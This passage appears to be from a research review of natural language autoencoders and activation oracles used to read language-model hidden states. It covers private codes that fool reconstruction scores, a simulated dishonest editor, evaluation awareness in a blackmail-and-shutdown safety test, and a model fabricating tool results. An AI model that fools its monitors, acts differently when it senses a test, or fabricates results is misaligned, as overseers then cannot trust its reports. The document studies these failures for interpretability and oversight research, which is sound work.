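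Dingeto describes 2% as a lower bound because the score is insensitive. In a control with topics known to be in the states, a test based on reconstruction identified the topic only 28% of the time. Repetition may also hide some dependence. If a description mentions Dallas in three snippets, changing one mention leaves two for the reconstructor to use.

To find out what the score does depend on, Dingeto also altered whole descriptions in several ways and measured how much of the original score of 0.84 remained.

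| Change to the description | Score | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

The score depends on the content words as a group, but few specific claims affect it on their own. Dingeto concludes that the score reflects the gist of the text. The hidden state may not contain most of the details, since Dingeto's probes seldom found specific facts in it. In that case, the reconstructor should ignore them, and the verbalizer can fill in whatever sounds likely. The score does not distinguish true details of this kind from false ones.

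Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, but neither solved the problem. Both raised the reward, but the flip test showed no improvement. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what the reward counted as a claim.

Flips can also underestimate how easily someone could deliberately get a false claim past the score. On the RECAP version of Pythia-160M, replacing a true word with a random false one lowered the score by 0.173. When Dingeto simulated a dishonest editor who picked the false word that lowered the score least, the drop was only 0.022. Someone who relied on the score to detect lies would miss most of those chosen this way.

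### False wording that only one reconstructor understands

Words may also lose their ordinary meanings during training. The verbalizer and the reconstructor learn together, and any convention they share will improve the score. Suppose the verbalizer often writes "market" when a story takes place in a forest. The reconstructor can learn to build a forest state from the word "market". The score then doesn't penalize the wrong word, because the reconstruction is still accurate.

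Dingeto looked for such private codes in the small models trained on template stories, where the truth of every claim is known exactly and the saved state comes before the activity and the ending. One description scored 0.94, and its five claims compare with the story as follows:

| | Story | Description | Drop in score after a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
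| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

Three false claims affected the reconstruction, while the only true one made almost no difference. The word "paint" can't have described the activity, because the model had not reached that part of the story. The word must have given the reconstructor some other information about the state.

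Codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs, which covered two kinds of story. In the affected parts of the description, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

To confirm that these were conventions between two particular models, Dingeto repeated the flips with an independent reconstructor that had never been trained on the pair's descriptions. For such a reconstructor, "market" has no special meaning, so replacing it with another false place should make little difference. A true word such as "forest" should still help, because its meaning doesn't depend on the pair. As predicted, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23% in the parts of the descriptions that carried codes, while true claims remained grounded. If the independent reconstructor had merely been less capable,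 the true claims should have become less grounded too. The overall score also fell, by 0.17 to 0.38. The pattern was the same when Dingeto trained an independent reconstructor on descriptions with different phrasing and order.

The two tests detect different things, so this need not conflict with the finding of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that their NLAs contain little hidden coding. Paraphrasing reveals a code that depends on phrasing or order, but not one that consists of false claims, because a good paraphrase preserves the claims. "Mia is at the market" still places her at a market when reworded or translated into French. Šekrst and Geld describe the possibility of a code made of gibberish, which a paraphrase would destroy.

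The deletion experiment is better evidence about the Claude NLAs. If codes of Dingeto's kind were widespread in them, deleting false claims should have hurt reconstruction at least as much as deleting true ones, but on average it hurt less. The false claims that did help may have been partly true or codes. Testing them with an independent reconstructor could distinguish these cases, since partly true claims would help it and codes would not.

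The story experiments may also exaggerate the risk. Every description had to name an activity and an ending even though the state could not contain them, so the verbalizer always had spare words that could carry other information. Free-form descriptions don't require such claims. But Dingeto saw a similar pattern in an NLA trained on Pythia-160M, which had learned from ordinary text. Without RECAP, reconstruction depended on 48% of the words the verbalizer stated (at the 0.02 threshold), and only 6% of them were true. With RECAP, no codes appeared in the story models, and the gap on Pythia narrowed but did not close.

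### Better reconstruction, worse descriptions

If FVE measured accuracy, more training on reconstruction should make descriptions more accurate. In the Claude NLAs, the share of false claims about the text stayed flat while writing quality steadily declined. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that, with the standard training method, descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but contained more and more unsupported details. The two results may differ because Lek and colleagues studied Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models instead of Claude.

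Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to requiring a single rebuilt vector. Many states fit the same description, and the guess with the smallest average squared error is their mean. Suppose for simplicity that a state is one number. Under one description, the state is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Under another, it is 0 with probability 3/4, and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. The best guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so the two descriptions earn the same reward even though they convey different things about the state.

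Their alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole distribution of states compatible with a description and rewards the verbalizer when the actual state is likely under that distribution. Descriptions from a verbalizer trained this way remained as useful for predicting behaviour, and unsupported details and writing defects increased less. The reward still measures only how well a description narrows down the possible states, so in principle a description written in a private code could also score well.

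Bazzani and Mossing followed several tests over the course of training on Qwen3-8B, averaging 12 runs that covered four versions of the NLA. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Over the remaining 400, the reconstruction reward kept improving but the tests diverged:

| Test | After the first 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Naming a secret word | kept improving for most of training |
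| Naming an injected concept | kept improving for most of training |
| Inferring a blogger's age group | stayed flat |
| Telling whether a hint misled the model | stayed flat |
| Inferring a book's historical period | declined |
| Identifying a method for a mathematics problem | declined |

For the mathematics test, Qwen3-8B had to answer 4,913 problems without writing out any reasoning. The NLA produced five descriptions of the state at the last token before each answer, and an LLM judge checked whether any of them mentioned a plausible way to solve the problem. The model may have used a different method, so the test is an imperfect measure of accuracy. But this was equally true throughout training, so it doesn't explain the decline.

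Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the state may contain information about the method that does little to help rebuild the state. Their descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so anything the verbalizer added had to displace something else. A phrase that helps locate the vector, such as a quotation from the problem, would tend to replace one more useful to a human reader. Content from other layers likewise improves the reward only if it helps rebuild the state at layer 24.

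The scores may instead be flat because the state contains little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, in which case no improvement in reconstruction could bring it out. In the hint test, Qwen3-8B sees 30 questions with the correct answer marked and then one with an incorrect answer marked. The judge has to work out from the description whether the model would have answered correctly without the mark. The hint test of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues covers only what the marks indicate, which is a fact about the text.

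Results on secret words and injected concepts kept improving after round 100, so stopping every run there would have lost those gains. No single stopping point was best for all the tests, and the reconstruction score did not show when the descriptions of mathematical methods and historical periods began to get worse.

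## Scoring claims about beliefs that cannot be observed

The hardest claims to score are about what a model believes. In practice, it matters whether a model thinks it is being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use. One of Anthropic's safety tests examines whether Claude Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description of one of its hidden states included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Researchers cannot directly observe whether Opus believed this, so they can only work out what else should happen if the claim is true and then check whether it does.

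### Changing what the model should believe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should raise or lower Opus's belief that it was in a test, and checked whether the descriptions changed to match. They compared transcripts of tests with transcripts of ordinary use. They steered the model by adding or subtracting a vector associated with testing in its hidden states. They also had Claude rewrite test prompts to resemble requests from real users. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who wanted to identify a compound they had just made in the lab.

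To score a transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated a description at each. The grader they had checked by hand then decided whether each description showed awareness of a test. If at least one did, they counted the whole transcript as aware.

On internal coding transcripts, which served as a control, this measure detected awareness in 2 of 50 (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The measured rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. The rate of voiced suspicion was above 5% only on the blackmail test.

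Crossing the 5% line means little by itself because the line is so close to the control rate. The control found 2 cases in 50 coding transcripts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation that scored 6% might therefore not differ from ordinary coding, while a much higher score would be hard to explain as noise.

Counting a transcript as aware after one flagged description also makes the percentages hard to interpret, because each transcript has 50 chances to be counted. If these chances are independent, a rate of 4% requires only about one flagged description in 1,200, and one flagged description in 100 would produce a rate of about 40%. Sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise every score without any change in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and warn that the measure is not calibrated, so a score of 20% does not mean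 the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the scores only to compare evaluations or conditions.

The other two manipulations gave results in the expected direction. On all six evaluations tested, steering towards awareness raised the score and steering away lowered it, even where the model never voiced suspicion. The more realistic prompts scored no higher than the originals on any of the eleven evaluations, although several differences were within noise.

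Contrary to the general pattern, the descriptions in the blackmail test showed awareness less often than the model voiced it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to sampling only 50 tokens from responses that run to thousands. If Opus voiced its suspicion in 30 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 would miss that passage about 60% of the time. But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because descriptions at tokens next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it either. This is the one case where the transcript gives good independent evidence of the suspicion, and the descriptions mostly missed it. A low score elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

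### What else changes with the belief

Šekrst and Geld accept that the manipulations show that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. They object that nothing identifies this state as a belief. A state that encodes how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond to the same manipulations in the same way.

Some of the graded examples support the objection. The phrase "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as awareness, whereas "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. The first phrase does refer to a test, since GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions. But a model can recognise the style of a question without concluding that it is being evaluated, just as a tutor can recognise an exam question brought by a student.

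Separating a model's belief that it is being tested from the prompt's appearance requires prompts that resemble tests but come from real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included one such set, real user traffic that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around safeguards. This traffic can look much like an alignment evaluation, but awareness scores on it were low, so harmful content alone doesn't seem to explain the high scores on alignment tests. The capability benchmarks lack a similar control, such as chemistry homework questions from real students.

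Steering comes closer to isolating the belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the steering vectors from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt, so benchmark formatting can't explain the effect, but the topic of testing still might. Adding such a vector resembles Bazzani and Mossing's concept injections, and NLAs can often name the injected concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so a description could mention testing because of the vector itself, even if the model had concluded nothing about its situation.

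A second measure of the belief would help only if it didn't respond to the same irrelevant features as the first. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports linear probes that separate test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model. The test prompts were 100 school mathematics problems and 100 questions about common misconceptions, and the ordinary prompts came from real conversations with a chatbot. A probe that only distinguished arithmetic from conversation would also score well. A control with random probes makes it unlikely that an arbitrary direction would separate the prompts, but it can't show whether the trained probe learned the wrong difference. If such a probe agreed with an NLA, both might be detecting the format.

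The best answer to the objection is probably a more specific control. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much this can matter in a related experiment. Language models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert favoured a particular wrong option, and then explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the hidden states that encoded which option the expert had named, and tested whether altering the states along it affected the explanation. In the strongest case, the effect was reliably larger than that of a random direction with matching geometry, so it would have passed the usual control. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of it evidently had nothing to do with which option the expert had named.

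Eftekharizadeh therefore recommends reporting only the excess over such a control:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0),$$

where $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of an intervention aimed at the variable of interest, and $\Delta(I_0)$ the effect of one built in the same way without information about that variable. The two interventions should also change the states by similar amounts, which has to be checked because vectors of equal length don't guarantee it.

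For evaluation awareness, a useful comparison would be a vector built from a prompt that presents the scenario as part of a novel, which makes it artificial but not a test. If adding that vector raised awareness scores almost as much as adding the testing vector did, the descriptions would mainly reflect artificiality.

Researchers could also ask a verbalizer to choose between a claim and its negation instead of waiting for the claim to appear. StateWitness, described in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, scores questions about deception by the margin between two such answers. Asking for a choice would distinguish a denial of awareness from an omission, which an NLA description leaves unclear. But Šekrst and Geld's objection would still apply, because benchmark formatting could shift the margin too.

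### Same tokens, different states

AObench includes a check for text inversion that keeps the visible tokens the same and changes what came before them. The researchers who ran the early sycophancy test on activation oracles had already tried this check.

Researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems for a reasoning model. In one pair, the first problem said a swimming pool was 25 metres long and 10 metres wide, while the second gave its floor area, 250 square metres, but not its dimensions. From the model's reasoning they collected 54 fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that gave no hint of whether any information was missing. They then gave an oracle the model's hidden states for these fragments in both contexts.

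The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 pairs. It never correctly identified the missing information, and it reported that something was missing for 59% of the fragments from complete problems. An accuracy test on the incomplete problems alone would have hidden this failure, because it would have counted the oracle's frequent reports of missing information as correct.

The result doesn't prove that the oracle ignored the states. The model may not have represented the gap at all, or may not have represented it at those words. A linear probe trained on the same states could show whether there was a difference to detect.

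The researchers also edited the reasoning that came before a point where the model backtracked. In one case, they replaced an algebraic check that 17 × 23 = 391 with a check of the last digit. The oracle received the states for the same few characters, ". Wait,", in both versions. It correctly switched its explanation from algebraic identities to digits, but the phrase "units digit" came immediately before those characters in the edited text. Across 15 such edits, every correct change in the oracle's answer repeated a keyword from just before the point it was reading. The oracle did use information from outside the visible tokens, but only information it could have gotten by recovering recent text.

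The oracle did better when the researchers altered the states directly. They added a weak vector for the concept of pirates, which left the model's text almost unchanged. A language model that read only the text did not detect the change, but the oracle did. Oracles can therefore respond to differences that the text doesn't reveal, at least when someone has added a distinct concept. It is less clear whether they can detect subtler differences that arise in normal operation.

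Running the verbalizer with no hidden states also helps test claims about concealment. The same researchers asked oracles whether Qwen models were hiding information about subjects that Chinese models tend to censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle always distinguished these subjects from harmless ones. But an ordinary copy of Qwen given the transcript did about as well on most prompts, and an oracle that received no states disclosed censored facts more readily than one that did. The oracle's training had apparently loosened the model's censorship. A report that the model is hiding something may therefore come from the oracle's existing knowledge of the subject.

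### Whether a hint caused the mistake

Investigators are usually interested in a model's beliefs because they affect its behaviour. If a model repeats a user's false claim, they may want to know whether the claim misled it or it would have made the same mistake anyway. They can check this by removing the claim and running the model again, although they cannot check the belief itself.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether a hint influenced Qwen3-8B by having it answer the last question five times with a black square marking a wrong answer and five times without the square. If the model chooses the marked option but answers correctly without the square, the hint influenced it. If it gives the same wrong answer with and without the square, the hint did not. They dropped questions on which fewer than four of the five answers agreed, and kept 438 of each kind, matched for difficulty. Without this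 matching, a judge could have done well by assuming that Qwen would get hard questions wrong anyway.

The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the NLA's description of the state at the last square and estimates the probability that the hint influenced the answer. It also receives 48 other descriptions, each labelled with the correct verdict. The score is the AUC of its estimates. The judge can learn from the labelled examples any difference between descriptions from cases where the hint influenced the answer and cases where it did not. A good score would therefore show that the descriptions contain information about the hint's influence, but not that any of them correctly states that the hint misled the model.

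Scores stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes to the NLA's design helped much. The state may lack the information, or the position that Bazzani and Mossing read may be too early. If the marked option isn't the last one, the model hasn't yet read the remaining options, so it may not have settled on an answer.

Their fabrication test covers a different kind of claim, that the model knows it is making something up. They wrote 62 clerical tasks, such as looking up a record or checking a status, that Qwen couldn't complete because a tool it needed was broken. They kept the cases where Qwen reliably invented the missing information without admitting it. They averaged the hidden states around the invention, generated 48 descriptions, and had Opus rate whether each one indicated that the information was false. One successful description mentioned "mock license records".

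On transcripts without fabrication, about 1% of descriptions met the same standard, so false alarms were rare. But a phrase such as "mock license records" doesn't establish that Qwen knew it was deceiving anyone. The state might have represented the record as sample data, as it presumably would if a user had asked for a realistic example. Transcripts of such requests would make a good control, because the information is invented but nobody is deceived. Results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use the test to compare versions of the NLA.

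### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

A marked answer is an unusually simple cause of a model's behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested whether descriptions of hidden states help explain it. In one conversation, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. It wrongly stated that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the range is 2 to 11. The misleading parameter names caused the mistake, which occurred in 26 of 30 responses with the original names but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them `a` and `b`.

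They automated this kind of investigation:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Another model picks out behaviour that seems unexpected.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in different ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

Each edit then becomes a claim that making it would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers kept a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible, since the agent had thought them worth testing. The researchers didn't use the explanation as an answer key, because it may be partly wrong.

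A separate predictor model received the transcript and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also send up to five requests to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. The table shows the AUC for three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
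| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved on reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with more or fewer requests, and after an automated overnight search for better instructions.

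Access to the NLA changed the verdict of the predictor, Opus, on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards the view that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

In one case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA descriptions instead suggested that Gemma was listing famous streamers, which is plausible because xqc is one. Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. With only the transcript, it had leaned towards the correct answer.

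The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among 479 true claims, an LLM judge found only three (0.6%) for which any description stated that one caused the other. Vaguer supporting clues were more common for true claims (47%) than for false ones (30%), but adding them to the prediction based on the transcript raised the AUC by only 0.001.

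The descriptions may still be true. A description of the `randomNum` state that mentions a number "between min and max" is accurate and even helpful, but anyone can see those names in the program. A secret word stands out in a description because it is absent from the prompt, while the cause of an ordinary mistake is harder to pick out because it is usually in the prompt, along with many things that did not cause the mistake.

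The test has several limits. The predictor couldn't intervene on the model, since this would have come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows how well a perfect reader of hidden states would do, and most of the behaviours were simple. In a blog post on the same work, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations. They still consider the failure on simple, checkable causes a discouraging sign for harder cases.

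Evaluation awareness is one of those harder cases because it is difficult to change a model's belief that it is being tested without changing anything else. Karvonen and colleagues note that claims about beliefs often also imply a prediction. For example, the claim that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them otherwise. They regard descriptions of hidden states as only suggestive evidence for such causal claims.

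They also tested how much the NLA had added to four published case studies by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour, without its cause, and asked for five possible explanations. In every case, the explanation the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Earlier research on one of the four behaviours, planning ahead in poetry, may have been in the models' training data. But if an explanation is easy to guess from the behaviour, its appearance in an NLA description is weaker evidence that the verbalizer read it from the state.

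### Steering with an edited description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used descriptions to intervene on the model. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description of the state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, and Opus normally ended the next line with "rabbit". This suggested that it had already planned the rhyme. They tested the idea as follows:

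1. Edit the description so that "rabbit" becomes "mouse", "habit" becomes "house" and "carrot" becomes "cheese".
2. Have the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and subtract one from the other to get $\Delta$.
3. Add this difference to the real state $h$ at the end of the first line, with its strength set by $\alpha$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

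4. Let the model write the second line.

When the steering was strong enough, Opus stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The method worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A success shows that the edited words correspond to a change in the state that can affect the rhyme in the expected way, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the description. The original also contained an invented quotation, "Foolish poetry!", but both versions included it, so its effect should largely cancel out in the subtraction. A success also doesn't prove that the state contained a plan to write "rabbit", because a vector that promotes "mouse" might change the ending whatever the model had planned.

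A stricter test replaces the whole state with one rebuilt from the edited description, so the description has to supply everything the model needs from that state. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The test may have failed on Opus because the plan is at another layer or spread over several tokens, or because the reconstruction was too inaccurate.

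Another experiment avoided putting the desired answer into the edit. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked Opus for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions of the state at the end of the formula, and steered Opus with the resulting difference, averaged over five descriptions. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. Promoting words from the edited description would not explain this change, because the edit didn't tell Opus to choose an odd number.

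Opus's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model. The random vector is also a weak control, as Eftekharizadeh's scrambled labels show. A better control would be to edit the same descriptions in an unrelated way, or to start from a description that mentioned a reward when the prompt contained none. If editing a false description steered the model equally well, that would show that the reconstructor can turn sentences into effective vectors, but not that the verbalizer had described the state correctly.

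Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about what earns a reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the added vector may work like a new sentence in the prompt, stating that even numbers are penalised. They accept that the state influenced the choice of number. But the state could have been a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards even numbers, and the same steering would have changed the answer in each case.
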